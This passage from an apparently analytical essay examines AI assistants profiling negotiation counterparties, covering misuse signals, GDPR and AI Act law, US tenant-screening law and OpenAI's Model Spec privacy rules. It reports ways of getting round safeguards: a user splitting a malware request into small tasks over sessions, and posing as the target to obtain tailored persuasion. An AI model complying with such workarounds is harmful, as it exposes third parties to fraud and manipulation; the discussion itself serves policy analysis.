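In one of OpenAI's cases, users probably based in China had ChatGPT write e-mails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. They gave it screenshots of one person's LinkedIn page so that it could refer to that person's career. Salespeople routinely use Crystal or Humantic AI in much the same way, and OpenAI acknowledges that the requests sometimes looked like ordinary recruiting. It became suspicious because the users used a fake company as cover and took an interest in geopolitics. One of them also wanted to install software that swaps faces on live video. OpenAI found no evidence that anybody replied to the e-mails.

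Each obvious sign of harm that an assistant could look for in a request also appears in ordinary requests and is missing from some harmful ones.

| Sign | Ordinary request with the sign | Misuse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a home address | A tenant wants to serve court papers on her landlord | A fake job offer by e-mail |
| Asks about family | A company checks whether its own buyer is related to the sales director | A fraudulent call to a help desk |
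| Asks about daily routine | An employee asks when her manager is usually free to talk | Extortion using stolen accounts |
| Keeps the research secret | Almost anybody preparing for a negotiation | Open harassment of a former partner |
| Has many targets | A recruiter looks for candidates | Stalking one person |

The threat reports describe only users whom the companies judged to be hostile, so they can't show how often these signs mislead, and we can only judge that roughly. Secrecy is nearly useless as a sign, because few negotiators tell the other side what they have looked up. A large number of targets is also weak evidence, because sales and recruitment depend on contacting many people. Questions about where somebody goes outside work are more worrying, because a negotiator seldom needs the answer.

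If misuse is rare, even a fairly good warning sign will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 requests about a named person come from someone who means harm, and that 8 of those 10 are for a home address, as are 2% of the other requests. The assistant would receive 8 harmful requests for an address and about 200 harmless ones, so about 96% of the requests it flagged would be harmless.

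Refusing all 208 users could still be right, because most of the harmless ones can ask the person directly or go through a lawyer or a court, while one of the other eight might hurt somebody. Banning all 208 or reporting them to the police would be much harder to defend. How reliable a sign has to be therefore depends on what the company does when it sees one.

The best sign of misuse in these cases is a false identity. All eight campaigns on Casoria and Romano's list involved impersonation, fake job offers or phishing, whereas the purchasing employee writes to the sales director under his own name. This sign is occasionally misleading, since investigative journalists and mystery shoppers also pretend to be someone else. The bigger problem is that a fraudster can ask an assistant for the research and invent the false identity elsewhere.

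Splitting up the work can hide other signs of misuse. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who wanted malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly harmful requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he broke the job into small tasks over several sessions. On the dating apps, Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation showed how the studio made its money.

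A company can catch more of this misuse by looking at many conversations together, but doing so requires keeping and examining the conversations of users who have done nothing wrong. The company would protect counterparties partly by giving its own users less privacy.

### Whether people-search sites already offer all this

A defender of profiling could say that refusals achieve little, because people-search sites sell Americans' addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names to anyone. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) notes that these records often cost a few dollars or even cents. Abusers have used them for decades to find, stalk and sometimes kill people. Sherman also asked Gemini and ChatGPT for someone's home address. Both refused, but when he asked where else to find one, both described places to look, and Gemini named specific sites.

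Sherman draws the opposite conclusion from this history. Like the Supreme Court in the case about FBI rap sheets, he thinks paper records protect people because they take effort to find. A website reduces that effort, and a chatbot that provides the address reduces it a little further. Harrison Dupré adds that people-search sites are crowded and hard to use, while Grok quickly checked their records against social media, workplace pages and school records.

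The sites sell addresses, but an assistant can also work out who is short of money or lonely, or which relative somebody would do anything to protect. Before AI, the operators in Anthropic's surveillance cases needed analysts to reach this kind of conclusion. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts now runs from a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month.

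Cheap profiles could make it profitable for fraudsters to target almost anybody. Suppose that a profile costs $3 and raises the share of people who click from 12% to 54%, as in the phishing experiment. Profiling 100 people would cost $300 and bring 42 extra clicks, or about $7 each. If a human researcher charged $50 a person, each extra click would cost about $120, and only people with a lot of money would be worth targeting. Part of the increase in clicks may have come from better writing, so the real costs per click could be higher, but AI profiles would still cost far less per click than human research.

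The argument that this information is already available is stronger when someone is targeting one person. An assistant saves a stalker a few dollars and perhaps an hour, and a former partner may not need to search at all. A refusal would hardly delay someone who had been planning for weeks. It might stop a user who asks for an address in anger and would have calmed down before finding it elsewhere, but none of these cases or experiments shows how often that happens.

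## What data protection law allows

European law probably leaves the private seller in the car sale free to look up her buyer, but it requires the company in the supplier talks to justify its research on the sales director, limit it and usually tell the director about it. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. Its laws mostly regulate particular uses of a report about a person, such as deciding whether to rent them a home.

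The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Courts decide what these laws mean. Regulators publish guidance that shows how they are likely to enforce the laws, but it doesn't bind judges. Neither courts nor regulators have said much about assistants that research a named person, so lawyers must reason from older cases about a parish website, a security camera and a tennis association.

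### Public facts and guesses

The GDPR's definition of personal data makes no exception for publicly available information. In the 2008 Satamedia case, the EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that a Finnish company was processing personal data when it passed on income figures from public tax records. Consulting personal data also counts as processing, so an assistant that opens the buyer's web page is processing his data even if it saves nothing.

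Under settled EU law, opinions and guesses about a person also count as personal data. In Nowak (2017), the CJEU decided that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were the trainee's personal data. A guess that the car buyer is short of money is therefore personal data about him, whether or not it is true.

The GDPR defines "profiling" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as using automated processing to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A personality score is profiling, and so is an estimate of the most a buyer would pay, but a list of a sales director's past jobs isn't. The law doesn't ban profiling, but it gives people specific rights against it.

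The GDPR protects only living people, so an obituary of the sales director's husband contains none of his personal data in the legal sense. But the fact that she was recently widowed is her personal data.

### A private person looking someone up

The GDPR does not apply to an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, an explanatory note reproduced on gdpr-info.eu, limits this exemption to activities with no connection to a professional or commercial activity. Its examples of personal activities include letters, address books and social networking.

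The CJEU has read this exemption narrowly. Its first major ruling on it, in 2003, concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish who had put up a website about her colleagues. One page mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The court held that the exemption didn't cover Lindqvist because she had made the information available to an unlimited number of people.

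Recording people can fall outside the household exemption even if the footage is never published. František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic after somebody repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When another window was broken, the footage helped to identify two suspects, one of whom asked the regulator whether the camera was lawful. EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš* reproduces the 2014 judgment, in which the court held that the exemption didn't apply because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting. The court added that people may keep letters and address books even if these touch on others' private lives, and that the law could take account of Ryneš's wish to protect his family.

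It is unclear what "outwards" means for an internet search. *The Expanding Scope of the Data Protection Directive* (2016), a note on the case, criticises the court's spatial approach as both too broad and too narrow. A seller who searches for a stranger from her kitchen is looking outwards in one sense, but she is also keeping notes for herself about someone she will meet. She wants to make money from the search, but she isn't a car dealer.

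No reported CJEU ruling decides her case. The exemption probably covers her, because otherwise anyone who searched for a seller's name before buying a second-hand sofa would need a legal basis and have to send a privacy notice. She would lose the exemption if she posted the profile online or sold cars for a living. The company in the supplier talks can't use it, because it isn't an individual and is acting commercially.

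The other cases are less clear. A tenant trying to get her deposit back is dealing with her own home, so she is probably exempt, while a landlord who lets flats for income probably isn't. The employee in the pay talk is acting for herself, but at work. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, limits the exemption to activity outside any professional or commercial context. On that reading, she may well not be exempt.

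A privacy setting might also affect whether the exemption applies. *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026) reports that Hamburg's regulator thinks people lose the exemption if they let Meta train AI on what their smart glasses record. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, a car seller could lose the exemption by letting the AI company train on a conversation about the buyer. Nobody appears to have tested this, and few sellers would guess that the setting could affect their legal position.

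### Who is responsible

The GDPR puts most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. In the supplier talks, the controller is the purchasing company, because its employee does the research as part of his job. An AI provider working under a business contract is usually the company's processor. A vendor that builds and keeps its own personality profiles makes more of the decisions itself, so it is probably a controller too. If the employee used a private account for purposes his employer hadn't authorised, he could also become a controller.

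The company also has to check the tools it buys. According to Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping*, the EDPB has warned that organisations can face enforcement if they don't assess whether the developer of a third-party model processed data unlawfully to build it.

In the car sale, the household exemption covers the seller but not the company whose assistant she uses. According to the EDPB's statement on smart glasses, an AI provider may be a controller if a wearer asks about her surroundings and the AI analyses an image with other people in it. The provider then has to meet its own duties to those people and shouldn't leave this to the wearer. An assistant that searches for a named buyer does something similar with text. The statement is guidance, which Soares (2026) describes as nonbinding in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses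 Footage*.

Whether an AI provider is a controller when a private user looks someone up remains untested, and the buyer's protection in Europe depends largely on the answer. A provider could argue that it only supplied a tool and that the seller chose the person and the purpose. But unlike a phone company, the provider also decides which sources to consult about the person and what to conclude from them. In 2018 the CJEU decided that the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland could be jointly responsible with members for notes the members took about people they visited at home, even if the community never saw the notes, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. The comparison is imperfect, since the community shared its members' aim and an AI company has no stake in the price of a car.

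### The legitimate interest test

A controller needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is unrealistic because few negotiators would agree to let the other side study them. The likely ground is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a *legitimate interest*, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned outweigh it.

The most useful recent ruling is the CJEU's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024). In 2018 the Dutch tennis association sold members' details to two sponsors. One, a sports shop, got names and addresses for a leaflet. The other, a lottery company, also got dates of birth, phone numbers and e-mail addresses for a telephone campaign. The Dutch regulator fined the association €525,000 and argued that an interest is legitimate only if some law recognises it. The association thought any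 interest was legitimate unless it broke the law.

The court sided with the association on that question, so a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. But it interpreted the other two conditions strictly. Processing is not strictly necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way, and the association could have asked its members first. The national court also had to weigh what members expected when they joined a tennis club, the scale of the disclosure, and possible harm, including the risk that calls from a gambling company would lead to addiction.

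The purchasing company has a lawful interest in paying less, which meets the first condition. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on what information it collects. No court has applied the test to research for a negotiation, so the last column below is a prediction.

| What the company collects | Is it necessary? | Would the sales director expect it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
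| Her authority to sign and past deals | Yes | Yes | Lawful |
| When her sales quarter ends | Yes | Probably | Lawful |
| A personality score from her posts | Doubtful | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Her husband's death, to time a meeting | No | No | Unlawful |

The personality score may fail the necessity condition because the employee could ask the counterparty how she likes to receive offers, or prepare by thinking about her interests, as the students in the petrol station experiments did. A guess at her reservation price is more likely to meet the condition, since she won't answer a direct question about it. But that guess is also the information most likely to cost her side money, so it may fail when a court weighs the two sides' interests. The GDPR also requires data to be accurate, and published correlations suggest that personality scores often put people in the wrong half of the scale.

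If the AI provider is a controller in the car sale, it can cite the seller's interest as well as its own, because the law lets a controller rely on a third party's interest. It would probably be allowed to check whether the buyer is a dealer, but probably not to search his neighbourhood group for signs of desperation, because he wrote there for his neighbours.

The same test applies in Britain. Ogilvie-Harris (2024), in *The Court of Justice of the European Union decides that “commercial interests*, notes that the corresponding provision of the UK GDPR is identical, so the tennis ruling is still relevant there, though it doesn't bind British courts.

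### Inferring sensitive traits

A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing data about some traits. Article 9 bans the processing of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and of data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. It also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. It does not list debts, divorce or bereavement, although a negotiator might find these more useful to know about than a person's religion.

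The ban extends to inferences. In 2022, the CJEU ruled in Case C-184/20 on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an official body would have published the name of a manager's partner online. The court held that this was processing of sensitive data, because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. It took the same approach to data that can reveal a sensitive trait in a 2023 ruling against Meta, which Gauci (2024) discusses in *The KNLTB Case*. The court added that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. If an assistant wrongly concludes from the sales director's posts that she is a devout Catholic, the purchasing company can't defend itself by pointing out the mistake.

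The scope of this rule is unsettled. A surname may hint at ethnicity, and a photograph of lunch may hint at religion. If every hint triggered Article 9, hardly any company could keep a contact list. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest one limit for companies that collect training data. Such a company may be able to rely on an earlier, more lenient CJEU ruling about search engines if it picks up sensitive data incidentally and takes measures to keep such data out. An assistant that comes across the sales director's illness while checking her job history has arguably collected that information incidentally, but this argument no longer holds if the assistant then uses the information to suggest a meeting for the day after her treatment.

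Two exceptions matter for negotiations. The first covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and the CJEU applies it strictly. In 2024 it held that Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not authorise Facebook to process other data about it. The manager in the pay talk told only his team about his treatment, so he hasn't made it public. The second exception covers processing that is necessary for legal claims. It could help a party in the tenancy dispute who needs medical evidence for a court, but not a company that merely wants a lower price.

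### Telling the counterparty

Article 14 requires a controller that gets personal data about someone from a source other than that person to tell them. The controller must explain who holds the data, why and on what legal ground, what kinds of data they are, and where they came from. It must do so within one month at the latest, and no later than its first message to the person if it uses the data to communicate with them. If the purchasing employee researches the sales director on 3 March and uses what he found to write to her on 10 March, his company must inform her by 10 March.

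Regulators have enforced this duty even when the information is public. In 2019 Poland's authority fined a company about €220,000 for using contact details from public business registers without informing everyone listed, as described in Inside Privacy's *Polish Supervisory Authority Issues GDPR Fine for Data Scraping*. The authority said the company had informed about 90,000 people by email, and more than 12,000 of them had objected. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to inform people still in business, but sent the fine back for reconsideration.

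The British text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, has much the same rule and exceptions. A controller need not tell people what they already know, or notify them if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends partly on how many people are involved and how old the data are. The EDPB accepts that this exception may cover some companies that scrape the web to train AI, but warns them against relying on it routinely. A company that has researched one person and is about to e-mail her has a far weaker case for using it.

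The purchasing company would have a better argument under another exception, which applies when a notice would "seriously impair" the purpose of the research. Under European regulators' guidance, the notice by itself would have to defeat that purpose, as when a bank warns a customer that it is about to report him for suspected money laundering. Telling the sales director that the company has read her professional page wouldn't defeat the purpose, though telling her about a plan to exploit her self-doubt would. But by making that argument, the company would admit that she didn't expect such a plan, which counts against it in the legitimate interest test.

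In Britain, a further exception in Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a controller withhold records of its own intentions in negotiations with the person concerned, if disclosing them would probably prejudice the talks. An employer in pay talks can therefore withhold a note that it would go up to 5%, but the exception doesn't cover a list of the employee's debts. The exception may not apply to the sales director at all, since the company is negotiating with her employer, not with her personally.

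### What the counterparty can demand

A counterparty who suspects that a company has a profile of her can ask for a copy and its source without explaining why. In 2023 the CJEU held that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of his records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. The sales director could therefore ask for her file during the talks, though the company could remove its trade secrets. In Britain the company must give her what it finds in a "reasonable and proportionate search".

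A counterparty can require the company to correct wrong facts in her profile, such as her employer, but correcting a guess is harder. If she disputes a low score for agreeableness, the company may answer that the profile accurately records what a model predicted. In the Nowak case, the CJEU said that accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting the data, which supports her if the company treats the score as a description of her character. No court seems to have decided whether someone can have a personality prediction corrected. noyb's complaint about the murders ChatGPT invented tests the accuracy duty in a much simpler case.

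She can also object to the profiling. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Getting a better price on a supply contract is unlikely to count as a compelling reason.

The car buyer's position is worse. He can't make these demands of a seller who falls under the household exemption. He could ask the AI company whether it holds data about him, but his name may appear only in another user's private conversation, and a full answer could reveal what that user asked. The right of access mustn't harm other people's rights, so the company would have good reason to withhold at least the user's identity. It is also unsettled whether the company would have to search its users' conversations for his name.

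### Why the two cases come out differently

| Question | Car sale | Supplier talks | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data? | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| Does the household exemption apply? | Probably, to the seller | No | Untested for the seller |
| Who is the controller? | Perhaps the AI provider | The purchasing company | Guidance suggests the provider may be one |
| Is there a legitimate interest? | The provider would need one | For facts about her role | The test is settled, its use here isn't |
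| May the assistant infer sensitive traits? | Not if the provider is a controller | Only under an exception | Settled that inferences count |
| Must someone tell the counterparty? | Not the seller | Yes, by first contact | The duty is settled, the exceptions less so |
| Can the counterparty see the profile and object? | Not against the seller | Yes | Settled for companies |

The law protects the sales director, who expects some research, more than the car buyer, which is almost the opposite of what the ethical arguments supported. The director gets a notice, a copy of the data and a right to object, while the buyer gets almost nothing from the person who looked him up.

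The rules differ depending on who does the research. European data protection law developed around governments and companies that kept large files, and its drafters saw little danger in a private address book. Private individuals could then learn only a little about a stranger, but an assistant can now assemble a profile in minutes, so the distinction makes less sense. The law has no obvious way to respond except to hold the provider responsible, because millions of private users would mostly ignore rules aimed at them.

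### Manipulation and emotions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, and its bans have applied since February 2025. One bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that people can't consciously perceive. Another bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For the first to apply, the system must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

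Few of the tactics in the running cases would meet all these conditions. Timing a meeting to exploit the sales director's grief is manipulative on most philosophers' accounts, but grief isn't one of the listed weaknesses, and a worse supply contract may not be significant harm to her. The car buyer's need for transport by Monday is a kind of economic situation, but the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and overpaying by $800 probably isn't serious enough harm. A system that helped a lender find desperate people and push them into ruinous loans would fit the conditions much better.

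The Act is also unclear about how its ban on manipulation applies when an assistant suggests a tactic and a human carries it out. A company can break the ban without intending to, if its system has the forbidden effect, but a provider could argue that the user, not the system, manipulated the counterparty. A private person using AI for non-professional purposes has no duties as a user under the Act, so in the car sale any liability would fall on the provider. No court has yet tested these questions.

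A separate ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore doesn't stop an assistant from telling the employee that her manager's e-mail sounds irritated. It would cover a tool that infers his emotions from his face on a video call, if the company used it. The guidelines give the example of a system that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls.

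The supplier talks are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' emotions but not those of its staff. The sales director is at work during the call, but for a different employer. The ban is meant to protect workers from those with power over them, which suggests that it doesn't cover her. But its wording doesn't limit it to companies that use the tool on their own employees. Even if the ban doesn't apply, the purchasing company needs a legal ground under the GDPR for analysing her face.

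EU lawmakers have since revised the Act without abandoning these rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the simplification measures Parliament approved in June keep the law's main provisions and add a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

### Changes to European and British law

The European Commission proposed broader changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of early December 2026, it isn't law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Final negotiations can begin once Parliament has its own position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament has many proposed amendments to settle first, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 on privacy.

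The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same information might be personal data for one company but not for another that couldn't identify anyone from it. Of the proposed changes, this one would have mattered most to counterparties. White reports that the Council kept the existing definition, so the proposal looks unlikely to survive in its original form. Under either definition, a profile that begins with somebody's name would be personal data.

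The remaining debate about AI is mostly about training. The Council's text would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training models on personal data. According to Soares, the Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to this, but the Council would keep the ordinary right to object, which a company can sometimes override. Neither version would give a purchasing company a new ground for researching a sales director.

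The Commission's proposal on access requests could affect negotiations more directly. It would let controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person making it abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might then object that the sales director only wants her file to gain an advantage in the talks. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports from the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken employees' data rights. It also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

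Britain has already changed its law through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025. Most of the Act's data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. It wrote the "reasonable and proportionate" limit on searches into the right of access. It also created a list of recognised legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which a controller needn't weigh the other person's interests. Getting a better deal is not on the list, so the purchasing company still has to pass the full legitimate interests test.

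### Tenant research in the United States

The reversed tenancy dispute shows how American law works. Suppose the flat is in California and the assistant used the public fundraising page about the tenant's cancer to predict when she will be able to work and pay her rent.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the US federal law closest to this situation. It applies when a company that regularly assembles information about people supplies a report for deciding whether someone qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or a home. Besides finances, the report can cover a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", as most counterparty profiles would.

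If the Act applies, the company must use reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. A landlord who raises the deposit or refuses a lease because of a report must tell the tenant and name the company that supplied it. The tenant can then get a copy and dispute mistakes, which the company generally has to investigate within 30 days. These duties would give her much of what the car buyer lacks in Europe, including the knowledge that somebody has researched her.

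In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared only first and last names and marked him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party could seek damages over the alerts, because a false alert that stayed in their files had not caused the others concrete harm. A person with a false profile could therefore show concrete harm more easily if the profile had reached a landlord than if nobody had read it.

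It is less clear that an AI provider counts as a reporting company. The landlord certainly doesn't become one by searching court records himself. In 2012 Spokeo, a people-search site, paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act. It had told customers not to use the profiles for hiring, but the regulator said it hadn't enforced this. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York ruled on a case against Thomson Reuters, brought after a man lost a job because of an error in its CLEAR database. The court held that the company wasn't covered, because it didn't intend its data for decisions like hiring and had taken real steps to prevent that use.

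A general assistant looks more like CLEAR if its provider forbids tenant screening and enforces the rule, and more like Spokeo if it readily answers "should I rent to her?" In a related lawsuit filed in January 2026, job applicants argued that Eightfold AI's scores of candidates are reports under the Act. It is also harder for the tenant to rely on the Act because she already has her lease. The Act covers some reviews of existing customers, but it is uncertain how it applies to a landlord deciding whether to wait for his rent.

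The Fair Housing Act generally forbids a landlord to treat a tenant worse because of her ethnicity, religion, disability or children, however he learned about them. Cancer can count as a disability. He may demand rent from a tenant with cancer as he would from any other tenant, but if he gives healthy tenants more time to pay and refuses it to her because of the diagnosis, the assistant's forecast could become evidence against him.

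California's privacy law gives residents rights against larger businesses, including a right to see the personal information those businesses hold about them. It doesn't apply to a landlord with a few flats, but large AI companies exceed its thresholds. Its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, such as government records and whatever a business reasonably believes the person has made available to the general public. The definition does include any inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes.

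In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded from these two rules that an inference is personal information even if the facts behind it were public. Humantic AI says that California doesn't treat public information as personal data. That is true of the facts in its profiles but, on this view, not of the personality types. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but if they follow it, the tenant could ask the AI company for its prediction about her return to work, even though the fundraising page itself might fall outside the law.

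She would have more trouble getting the prediction deleted. California's ordinary deletion right covers information a business collected from the person herself, and this company got its information from the web and the landlord. The state's Delete Act partly fills the gap by covering data brokers, which it defines as businesses that knowingly collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August, brokers have had to check the site at least every 45 days and delete what they hold on the people who sent requests.

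A deletion request would remove some of the commercial records an assistant might consult, but not court files or the fundraising page, because the deletion system doesn't cover public information. It's also unclear whether an AI company is a broker. The company has no direct relationship with the tenant, but it sells access to an assistant, not a file about her. A vendor that sells ready-made profiles of named people fits the definition much better.

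Doxxing means exposing someone's private details so that others can harass or harm them. Most state laws against it apply only if the landlord publishes or passes on what he has learned, and either intends harm or is reckless about it. Texas makes it a crime to post someone's home address or phone number online with intent to cause harm. California and Illinois let victims sue. A landlord who privately reads the assistant's answer breaks none of these laws. He could break several of them by posting the tenant's new address in a neighbourhood group and urging people to go and collect his money, even if all the information came from public pages.

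## What AI companies' rules say about profiling third parties

European law may leave much of the car buyer's protection to the company behind the seller's assistant. AI companies have two kinds of rules that could protect him. Some describe how a model should behave, such as when it should decline to look something up. Others, usually called usage policies, set out what customers may do with the model, and a company can close the accounts of customers who break them.

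A behaviour rule affects whether the seller gets the buyer's home address when she asks for it, while a usage policy affects what happens to her if she gets it and then harasses him. OpenAI's main behaviour document is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a usage policy that applies to everyone who uses its model Claude, including firms that build products on it. Anthropic may warn customers who break the policy, or limit or end their access.

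OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has several worked examples about third parties. OpenAI released a new version on 29 October 2026, which seems to have kept the same general approach.

### Private information that anyone can find

Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, its assistant must not give out private or sensitive personal details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". A publicly available fact can therefore still count as private. Because privacy depends partly on context, OpenAI explains the rule mostly through examples.

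In the first example, someone in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and e-mail address. The assistant should give her office's contact details, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the assistant should decline and offer to help through official channels. Someone who wants a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, should get names and contact details, presumably because estate agents want customers to find them.

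In another example, a company looking for a business partner asks for a list of everyone who works at a fictional firm, Acme, with their e-mail addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. The assistant should withhold the private details, even if they have leaked, and suggest a better way to approach Acme. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation. It also counts as a violation an answer in which the assistant plans to collect names from LinkedIn, guess each person's work e-mail, test which addresses bounce, and then look for their homes on a city property map. OpenAI condemns this plan as a whole but doesn't explain whether collecting names from LinkedIn would be wrong by itself.

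By these examples, the purchasing employee in the supplier talks can get the sales director's office number and job history but not her home address. The examples all concern recorded facts, not conclusions such as the most a buyer would pay or how easily a negotiator gives in. "Private or sensitive information" could cover guesses, as "personal data" does in European law, but a model would have to infer this. OpenAI asks for citations with personal data where possible, which would help a user notice that a source is about somebody else with the same name.

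The privacy rule has root authority, the highest level in the Spec, so neither users nor developers can override it. For example, a firm that sells profiles of buyers can't get home addresses by telling the model that its customers are entitled to them.

The counterparty can't instruct the model either. Text on a web page has no authority over the model, because it might be an attempt to hijack the assistant. If the sales director writes on her page that AI tools must not profile her, the model should treat this as information about her wishes, which it may weigh, and not as an order. The Spec also opens with general commitments that OpenAI calls red lines, including one to protect people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this commitment covers the user but not the counterparty, who isn't interacting with the AI.

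### The neighbour's insecurities

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn him against the current mayor. The assistant should refuse and offer instead to draft a letter that isn't aimed at John personally.

This refusal rests on a rule about manipulating political views. The rule wouldn't apply if the user wanted John to pay too much for a car, although the letter might exploit the same self-doubt. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the Spec in February 2025, describes it as covering "all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". If that list is complete, a model should help with whatever it leaves out, which weakens the argument that OpenAI would want the model to refuse the car letter anyway.

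One of the red lines supports refusing a request to exploit the sales director's self-doubt in price talks. In it, OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", and doesn't limit this to politics. However, the red lines are in an overview written mainly for human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come after it. Helping would therefore go against a broad promise but not against any specific instruction on manipulation.

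OpenAI also considered how users might get around the political rule. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The assistant may give him general arguments and information about his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. The purchasing employee could use the same trick in a negotiation by posing as the sales director, describing her in the first person, and asking what would make "me" accept a lower price. The assistant might never learn that he was describing someone else.

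### Material the user supplies

The employee in the pay talk already has a year of notes and e-mails about her manager, so she may not need the assistant to search for anything. OpenAI's privacy rule has an exception for such material. The assistant may translate, summarise, classify or reformat sensitive content that the user has provided, even if it would refuse to supply the same content itself. For example, if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the assistant should make it. OpenAI reasons that rearranging information the user already has adds little risk. The assistant should also assume that the user has the right to share it.

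The exception covers only what is in the material. The assistant must not "create or infer missing parts" of content it would otherwise withhold, and it can't follow a link to fetch such content. The purchasing employee could paste in a message in which the sales director mentions her husband's death and ask for a summary, but he couldn't have the assistant open a link to a leaked file about her.

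It is hard to tell which conclusions the exception allows. Suppose the employee pastes in 40 of her manager's e-mails. Sorting them by topic is clearly classification. Working out from his absences that he has cancer looks like inferring a missing part, so the assistant should probably refuse. Calling him anxious or easily flattered is somewhere between the two. If a personality type isn't sensitive information, no rule forbids inferring one, so the assistant doesn't need the exception.

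OpenAI's reason for the exception supports a strict reading. The employee has the e-mails but not the diagnosis, so an assistant that infers it tells her something new about her manager's health. The same reason allows the assistant to repeat what she has told it, including that he has medical treatment on Thursdays. It doesn't settle whether the assistant may use that fact to pick the moment he is least able to resist. The exception lifts only the limits on sensitive content, so a general rule against exploiting people would still apply, but the Spec's detailed rule on manipulation is about politics.

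### What changed in October 2026

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" as they do more by themselves. The company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

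This could matter most for tactics that no rule mentions. Under the 2025 version, a model could treat such a tactic as allowed. Now it should also consider how the tactic would affect the sales director and whether a decent professional would use it. A model that took this seriously would refuse to exploit her bereavement, even without a rule about grief.

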